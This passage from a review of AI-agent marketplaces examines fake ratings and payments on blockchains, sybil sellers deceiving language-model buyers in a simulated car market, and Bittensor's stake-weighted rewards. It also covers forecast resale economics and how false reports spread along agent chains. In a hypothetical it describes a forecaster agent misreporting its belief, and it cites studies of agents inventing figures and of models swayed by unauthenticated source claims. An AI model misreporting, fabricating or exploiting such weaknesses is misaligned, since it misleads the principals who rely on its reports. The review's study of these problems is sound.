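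To flag coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent each reviewer the currency it needed for blockchain fees. They grouped reviewers whose money led back to the same source, even when the reviewers were on different blockchains.

This method detects a shared source of money, which doesn't prove shared control. Unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may receive their first money from the same exchange account. Xiong and colleagues excluded sources that were programs on the blockchain, but they do not report excluding exchanges or testing the method on reviewers whose owners were known. Some flagged reviewers may therefore be independent. The method can also miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source.

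The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there, and 73% of those were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a program. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the accounts then made no further transactions. Because the flagging rule ignored money sent by programs, it may not have counted this group.

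At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without proof of payment or a link to a task, and only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had made a payment of the kind x402 uses.

Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Ethereum looks most like a market where sellers buy praise, because flagged ratings were concentrated on agents that listed a service. On Base, flagged reviewers rated agents with no file roughly as often as agents with a service. Praising an agent that offers nothing wins no customers, so much of this activity looks like automated bulk rating.

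### Payments on x402

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, looked for fake customers. They identified 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted a payment as x402 if it used the protocol's usual form of authorised transfer and passed through one of 30 known facilitators.

Investigators of fake trading usually look for accounts that act at regular intervals, pay identical amounts, trade in large volumes or receive money from a single source. Honest AI agents can do all of these things, so signs of automation no longer distinguish fraud from real demand. An agent that checks a price every minute pays the same fee each time, all day, and a company that runs a thousand agents may fund them all from one account.

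Ling and colleagues instead asked whether the money reached anyone outside the group that sent it. They linked accounts mainly through shared funding and sorted the payments into three categories:

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a recipient outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

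A fictitious payment either goes from an account to itself or circulates within a group of accounts that no money leaves. Three accounts made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

An internal payment goes to another account in the same linked group, but some money leaves the group. In the largest group, 337 accounts made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. The recipient received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the account that had funded the payers. The group therefore spent only about $6,900 to create nearly a quarter of all x402 payments on Base.

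The evidence for these links is stronger than for the ERC-8004 reviewers. Ling and colleagues excluded exchanges and counted a shared funder only if nearly all the accounts it funded belonged to one operation. The three largest internal groups also showed other signs of coordination, such as money returning to the funder or most of the accounts starting on the same day. Even if every group without a second sign were independent, fictitious and internal payments would still make up 72% of the total, compared with 85% in the main estimate.

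A linked group may still have real customers. A platform that manages wallets on behalf of its users could produce the same pattern, with genuine purchases behind the transfers. Ling and colleagues therefore estimate only a range for the value of independent trade:

- The upper limit is $20.3 million, which includes everything they could not prove fictitious. Without the internal payments, it falls to $12.8 million.
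- The lower figure is about $188,000, the amount that went from payers with no identified link to services in Coinbase's public catalogue.

The true value could be below the lower figure, because a payer and a service can have the same owner without leaving a trace. It could also be far above it, because the catalogue does not include private services. Blockchain records alone cannot narrow the range.

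Accounts that paid for advertised services were also much busier at some hours than others, while those that made fictitious payments were active almost evenly around the clock. This suggests that people's daily routines affected when the advertised services' customers were active. But a genuine agent that works through the night would look fake by this measure.

Ling and colleagues also trained models to judge the 457,400 payers outside any linked group, and by majority vote the models flagged 88% of them as behaving like fakes. This adds little evidence that these payers are fake, because the models learned from people's judgements of behaviour that honest agents can also show.

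Fake payments are cheap partly because the facilitator pays the blockchain fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, though a second method gave $143,000. Fake payments can also raise a service's position on the website x402scan, which ranks services by their number of completed payments. When Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, the daily number of payments began its largest sustained fall. Some of the large groups were shutting down at about the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

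Between October and December 2025, the number of paying accounts fell from 175,234 to 46,791 while payments per account rose from 23 to 920, so the earlier boom had not come from new customers either.

### A later count with a different scope

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, worth $639,049, over 30 days ending in early August 2026. They found 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. They describe x402 as an active payment market.

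They did not test whether buyers and sellers were linked, so their total is comparable to the 136.7 million payments in the earlier study, not to the 15% that reached someone outside an identified group. They also covered a different period and used a list of 21 facilitators instead of 30.

The later count averaged about 388,000 payments a day, compared with 145,500 from January to June in the earlier one. Ling and colleagues had found that a single payer and recipient added about 395,000 payments a day in June, so one pair of accounts could explain the whole difference, although demand may also have grown. The average payment was 5.5 cents in the later count and 32 cents in the earlier one.

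The two ERC-8004 counts are also hard to compare because they come from different sources, so the difference between them does not measure growth. Xiong and colleagues counted registrations on the blockchain itself, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry service. Jin and colleagues report 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains, more than twice the total that Xiong and colleagues found on three. But Jin and colleagues report only 40,591 on Base, where Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 nearly three months earlier.

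### Fake sellers in a simulated market

Ling and colleagues found that two payment addresses accounted for 77% of the 25,163 Base listings in Coinbase's catalogue, which agents can search for sellers. Together, the two addresses had earned only about $2,200. Bulk listing is not necessarily deceptive, and the catalogue does not show how buyers would respond if it were.

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tested this in a simulated market for used cars rather than information. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models, traded for 50 rounds. One dishonest party controlled 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each name. Buyers could see up to five listings per round. After each purchase, they learned the car's true quality and rated the seller. A new seller started with a rating of 0.8 out of 1. When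 a fake seller's rating fell below 0.3, the dishonest party replaced it with a new name.

Three fake sellers earned less than 5% of all revenue. When there were nine, they made up three-quarters of the sellers but earned only 10 to 17% of the revenue, depending on the buyers' model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 bought more from them than Gemini 3 Flash did.

The fake sellers also reduced trade. Buyers made about ten bids per round when there were three fake sellers, but only six when there were nine. Some of this drop was probably unavoidable. If each seller has one listing and a buyer sees five at random, the buyer sees no honest offers 16% of the time when nine sellers are fake. But buyers also became more cautious, so the party behind the fake sellers harmed honest sellers even when it failed to sell its own cars.

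Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while fake ones ended at 0.4 to 0.5. Karten and colleagues nevertheless found that buyers did not use this difference consistently. A buyer that refused every seller rated below 0.7 would have avoided most of the established fakes, but not those that had just started again with a rating of 0.8.

Ratings would work less well for forecasts. If buyers approved of every correct forecast and no others, an honest seller of the 80% signal would have an average rating of 0.8, the same as a new fake identity. A seller of coin flips would average 0.5. Since ratings in this market reflect the last ten votes, the coin-flip seller's rating would be below 0.3 only about 5% of the time, so it would rarely need a new name.

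Karten and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they prompted buyers to be sceptical, compare the price with the usual range for the claimed quality, check whether the seller's rating fitted the description, and look for patterns across listings. With six fake sellers and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, this reduced the fake sellers' share of revenue by about 30% and changed the amount of trade little. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

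The second remedy was to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to be a better buyer. The share of fake sellers it detected rose from 88% to 92%, while the number of fakes it faced rose from three to about seven. It still bought from fake sellers at a rate of 11%. The study ran each market setting only three times, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Bittensor and voting by stake

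A market can make extra identities useless by basing influence on money instead of the number of accounts. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO, does this. It is divided into markets called subnets, each for a particular task, where miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's score counts in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. Splitting a stake among a hundred accounts therefore gives a validator no extra influence.

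The risk is that the richest participants decide what counts as good work. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed nearly two years of records from 64 subnets, ending on 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held most of the stake.

Stake also predicted rewards better than performance did. The table shows the typical range of correlations across subnets, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

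| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

This does not quite show that good work went unrewarded, because "performance" here means agreement among validators and there was no independent test of quality. Validators' rewards also depend on their stake by design. The result for miners is more surprising, because the reward formula that Lui and Sun describe uses the validators' stakes but not the miner's own. Miners that earn more may save more of their tokens as stake, in which case high rewards would lead to large stakes rather than the reverse.

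Bittensor has changed since then. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) describes the network up to March 2026, when it had 128 subnets. Each subnet has had its own token since February 2025. At first, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on its token's price, but since November 2025 it has depended on how much money flows into the subnet. In December 2025, total issuance of new TAO fell by half.

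These changes affect how rewards are divided between subnets. Within a subnet, according to Maymin, rewards still follow validators' scores. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, studies the returns on subnet tokens and does not test whether better work now earns more. Money may matter even more than before, because subnets that attract more of it also receive more new tokens.

### What the proposed fixes would cost

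Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to ERC-8004, none of which they tested. One is to replace the average with a median and limit ratings to a fixed scale, so that a single extreme rating cannot decide the result. This would be easy to do, but it would do little to prevent manipulation when an agent has few ratings. Rated agents on Base have about four ratings each on average, so five fake ratings, costing just over one cent in total, would be enough to control the median.

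Another recommendation is to require proof that the reviewer paid the agent. The registry would have to verify the proof itself, because 92.6% of the ratings on Base that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Even a verified payment may be fake. The largest x402 group spent about 0.02 cents per payment after getting its money back, while posting a rating on Base costs 0.27 cents. Requiring proof of payment would therefore raise the cost of a fake rating by less than 10%.

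A fee that the seller cannot get back would be more effective. Charging one cent would raise the cost of a fake rating on Base nearly fivefold, but it would double the price of a one-cent forecast. Xiong and colleagues also suggest having reviewers post a deposit or giving more weight to ratings from reviewers who have paid more. A deposit would discourage honest reviewers, who usually earn nothing for reviewing, and weighting ratings by payment would favour large customers.

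They also propose limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. This would force attackers to find separate sources of money, but it could treat thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange as a single reviewer.

For payments, Ling and colleagues recommend counting only money that reaches an outside party, or sales with separate confirmation that the seller delivered. The first method requires tracing the money behind each account and still misses hidden links. The second requires someone to confirm each delivery, which may cost more than a one-cent purchase is worth, and a delivered forecast can still be wrong.

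The sceptical prompt in *Agent Bazaar* takes almost no effort to write, although it adds to the computing needed for each purchase. The trained buyer's caution probably also made it pass up some good offers, since its rate of buying from honest sellers was only 17 to 33%.

Lui and Sun calculated how three changes to Bittensor's reward formula would have affected past rewards. The strongest change raised the correlation between miners' performance and rewards by up to 0.36, but it nearly eliminated the link between stake and reward, removing much of miners' reason to hold stake. The two milder changes raised the correlation by at most 0.04 and 0.01. All three measure performance by validators' agreement, so they would also reward validators and miners that agreed on a wrong answer.

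To prevent a few accounts from controlling a subnet, Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the level held by the account at the 88th percentile. In past records, this cap would have raised the share of accounts needed for a majority from between 1 and 2% to about 20%. But the holders in those records had no cap to evade, and introducing one would make fake identities worth creating again. If the cap were 100 tokens, a holder with 10,000 in one account would have the influence of 100, but could keep all of it by dividing the tokens among 100 accounts. Subnets have at most 256 participants, which limits this tactic but doesn't prevent it.

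## Copying, resale and the spread of bad information

A forecaster can recover the cost of its work by selling one answer to several buyers, but only if they don't resell it. A buyer that resells the answer competes with the forecaster, offering an identical copy without having to recover the cost of producing it. Copying also makes information harder to judge, because a buyer may get the same report from several sellers and mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

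### What resale does to the price

*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) gives an example with one seller and two buyers, each of whom values the information at 1. Traders meet in pairs at random and split the gain from each trade equally. If buyers cannot resell, each pays ½ and the seller earns 1.

If buyers can resell, the second buyer has two possible suppliers as soon as the first has bought. Ali and colleagues show that it then pays

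price = r / (2r + λ),

where r is the rate at which delay reduces the value of a trade and λ is how often each pair meets. If a pair meets once a minute on average and a minute's delay costs about 1% of the value, the price is about 0.01. The buyer loses almost nothing by waiting for its next meeting, while a supplier that lets the buyer go may lose the sale to its rival.

The first buyer can foresee this. If the seller will trade with anyone, each buyer would rather let the other buy first, so neither pays much. The seller does best by choosing one buyer and refusing to sell to the other until the first has paid ½, after which the price collapses. Ali and colleagues prove that when traders meet often, a single seller can earn no more than one buyer's payment this way, however many buyers there are.

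Suppose ten buyers each value the 80% signal at 30 and bargain in the same way. Without resale, the forecaster collects 150 for work that cost it 20. If buyers can resell the signal, the forecaster collects only 15, loses 5, and stops doing the work. A seller that invents its numbers has no such cost, so it can keep selling at any price above zero as long as buyers cannot tell its signals from real ones. Resale can therefore drive out good sellers that would otherwise have made a profit.

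The damage is smaller if information loses its value quickly. If a forecast is as likely to become worthless in the next minute as a pair is to meet, r equals λ and the second buyer pays ⅓. Buyers may also choose not to resell a forecast they want to bet on, since it is worth more if few others have it. Ali and colleagues do not model this choice.

Their remedy is for the seller to collect most of the money before it releases anything. With two buyers, it works as follows:

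1. The seller offers a single token, which is worthless in itself, to either buyer.
2. It then sells the information to the buyer without the token, for about ½.
3. The buyer with the token gets the information afterwards, from either supplier, for almost nothing.

The token saves its owner about ½. Because there is only one token for two buyers, the seller can charge nearly ½ for it and earns about 1 in total, as it would without resale. With ten buyers, the seller would sell nine tokens.

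The scheme raises no money from buyers who arrive later. It also assumes that everyone knows what the information is worth. If buyers can't see its quality, a seller with no useful information can also sell tokens, and with ten buyers it would collect nine payments before anyone saw a report.

### When trading gives the information away

A buyer can also leak a forecast by betting on it, because the bet moves the price and anyone can see the price. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that a price cannot keep revealing everything informed traders know, because nobody would pay for research that they could read from the price for free. Research would not stop entirely either, because the price would then reveal nothing and a trader who paid for information would profit.

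In their model, the way out is noise. The supply of the asset varies at random, so uninformed traders cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Traders buy information until doing so is no better than going without. If some traders end up informed and others don't, then

share of the information the price hides = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here c is the cost of the information, a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the asset's return that research can predict, divided by the variance of the rest. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves out about 11% of what informed traders know. Doubling the cost raises this to 22%. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because more noise makes information more profitable. More traders then buy it, until the price is as informative as before.

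Vives (2014) replies in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can combine traders' information efficiently without destroying the incentive to collect it. In his model, an asset's value differs from trader to trader. For example, a bank bidding for cash from a central bank cares about its own needs as well as the resale value. The bank cannot learn its own needs from the price, so it still pays for research, from which it also learns something about the value to others.

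Vives's reply works only if traders' valuations are not too similar. A prediction-market share that pays 1 if the answer is yes is worth the same to everyone who has the same information, so the reply does little for prediction markets unless the first bit of research is almost free. A better reply for these markets is that Grossman and Stiglitz assume traders cannot affect the price. Under a market scoring rule, a trader that moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 profits from the move, even though everyone can then read the new price. The market's sponsor pays for the research, so the price can reveal a great deal only if someone is willing to sponsor the market.

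### Private profit and social value

Whether the research is worth funding depends on what people do with it. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early news of something everyone will eventually see, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a material.

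He showed that foreknowledge can be very profitable to one person and yet useless to society. Suppose everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit costs 0.30 if it delivers only after a good harvest and 0.50 if it delivers only after a bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell 80 bad-harvest claims, which will be worthless, for 40 and buy 133 more units of good-harvest corn. But if everyone learns the same news, prices adjust and everyone ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway, so the community should pay nothing for the news.

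The same is true of the 80% signal if the buyer uses it for a bet of 100 at even odds. The buyer gains 30 on average, but the other side of the bet loses 30, and the 20 spent producing the signal is wasted. Society loses nothing when resale stops a forecaster from doing this kind of work.

The best reply is in Hirshleifer's own paper, which goes on to let people change what they produce. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn now for one of two options, the first yielding 25 extra units if the harvest is good and the second yielding 24 if it is bad. At the original prices, the first is worth only 7.50 and the second is worth 12, so everyone chooses the second. Once everyone knows the harvest will be good, they all switch to the first and grow more corn. Similarly, if the buyer of the 80% signal is deciding whether to build something, and the gain or loss of 100 is real output, the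 signal creates 30 of value for a cost of 20.

Secret knowledge still doesn't help production in this example. If only one person knows the harvest will be good, that person does best to grow for a bad harvest and sell the claims to people who don't know. After trading, though, they have a reason to publish the news, because they profit when prices adjust. Resale also spreads the news, so it can benefit society even though it ruins the forecaster.

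### One source counted five times

Spreading information widely is less useful if buyers lose track of where it came from. If five independent sources are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. It is right only 70% of the time if all five are copies of one source.

The buyer's confidence is further off than its accuracy. If it starts at even odds and treats five agreeing copies as independent, it multiplies the odds by 7/3 five times and reaches about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%, when the evidence supports only 70%. The mistake does no harm if the buyer would have acted at 70% anyway. But suppose acting gains 100 if the report is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong. The buyer then expects to gain about 84 by acting, but loses 230 on average.

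Reports often share only part of their error. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve and are equally reliable. If the errors of k sources have a correlation of ρ with one another, the sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth 1.7, and even a thousand are worth less than two. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake. If several agents each make a noisy observation of the same source, a buyer that counts only one of them throws away some evidence.

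People also mistake agreement between overlapping sources for independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several studies of this error, called "correlation neglect". A seller may also be able to mislead a language model about its sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that claims about where evidence came from changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing authenticated those claims. Models were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it was already plausible to them, which gives a dishonest seller a reason to choose plausible falsehoods.

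Removing exact duplicates does not make the remaining reports independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested agents that reported on the same evidence. A model that assumed the agents misread the evidence independently did not fit the results, so the researchers added a version with correlated misreadings. Shared errors can also come from the language models themselves, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found them more common among accurate models and models from the same developer.

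### A bad signal passed down a chain

A false report can do more harm when agents buy it, summarise it and sell it on. Consider a hypothetical chain:

1. A forecaster believes an event is 60% likely but reports 90%.
2. Three resellers each buy the report for a cent, reword it and offer it under their own names.
3. An analyst agent buys all three versions for a cent each. It starts at even odds, treats the reports as independent and arrives at 729 to 1, or 99.9%.
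4. A trading agent buys this figure for ten cents and spends $95 of its principal's money on 100 tickets that pay $1 each if the event happens.

The principal expects to gain almost $5 but loses $35 on average. The people who sold the tickets gain that $35, while the forecaster earns three cents and the analyst seven. A full refund from the analyst would return only ten cents. The agents in the middle had no reason to spend even five cents checking a report that cost them one cent.

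It is also hard to say who is to blame. The trading agent would not have paid 95 cents a ticket if the analyst had counted the report once, which would have given 90%, or if the forecaster had been honest, since triple counting would then have given only 77%. The principal could ask the analyst for a guarantee, but to back it the analyst would need far more money than it earns from the sale, and it couldn't recover any of that money from a forecaster whose name the resellers had removed.

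Experiments show that agents build on one another's errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents. In one example, the analyst calculated a growth rate of 8.3% from a figure that the researcher had made up. The chance that later checks could no longer catch a false claim rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last. Checks are therefore most useful early in the chain, before other agents turn a false claim into new ones. Agents can also correct errors, and *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a measure of whether errors grow or shrink along a chain.

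*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that a single falsehood could become a false consensus among agents working together. Its model predicts that a falsehood will start to spread if

transmission rate × connectedness > correction rate.

If every agent exchanges messages with three others (a connectedness of 3) and the transmission rate is 0.2, the falsehood spreads unless the correction rate is at least 0.6. In the experiments, falsehoods that researchers inserted without disguise almost never spread in most settings. Falsehoods spread much more when the message fitted the sender's role and hid its purpose, which is how a competent dishonest seller would write it.

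The agents in these experiments were cooperating on tasks, not trading, so the results show that errors can spread between agents but don't measure how much money buyers lose to resold reports. Damage to whole markets is still a prediction. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a crisis among trading agents could spread to the wider economy, and compare it to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have caused. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how false beliefs could become permanent if agents store unverified claims and reuse them, partly by analogy with how rumours spread among people.

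### Provenance, payment and limits on resale

A provenance record lists where each claim came from and who changed it. With one, the analyst in the chain above could have seen that its three reports had one source, and the buyers could have found and withdrawn everything based on the false report. Withdrawal matters because *From Spark to Fire* found that detecting falsehoods did not reliably contain them unless the system also isolated them or undid their effects.

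If a forecaster believes 60% but reports 90%, a record of the report won't show the difference. Resellers also have a reason to omit the forecaster's name, since buyers who knew the name could go directly to the forecaster. A signature can prove who issued a report, but not that the signer listed all its sources.

Paying only for new contributions removes the reward for copying. A market scoring rule does this automatically. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of dataset releases, paying for every report filled the record with repeats. Tomašev and colleagues propose passing credit back along a chain of agents according to how much each contributed to the final result. This would pay the forecaster for its work, but it requires someone to judge the result and good provenance records to show who contributed what.

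A sponsor could also pay the forecaster directly and let everyone use the forecast for free. If ten buyers each use the 80% signal for a productive decision, they gain 300 in total from work that cost 20. In *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, Shavell and van Ypersele compare government rewards for inventions with exclusive rights to sell them. Rewards encourage innovation without creating a monopoly, but the government needs enough information to set them at the right level. In their model, letting innovators choose between a reward and exclusive rights is better than offering only exclusive rights. For forecasts, a sponsor could base the reward on a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known.

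Limits on resale would restore the forecaster's income from all ten buyers without requiring anyone to judge the forecast. A contract or copyright could protect a long report, but would hardly protect a single number that a buyer can repeat in a sentence. Secure hardware could hide the number and release only a decision based on it, although the decision may reveal the number. Limits that worked would also keep useful forecasts from people who could have used them to make better decisions, and would give anyone who broke them another reason to hide the source.
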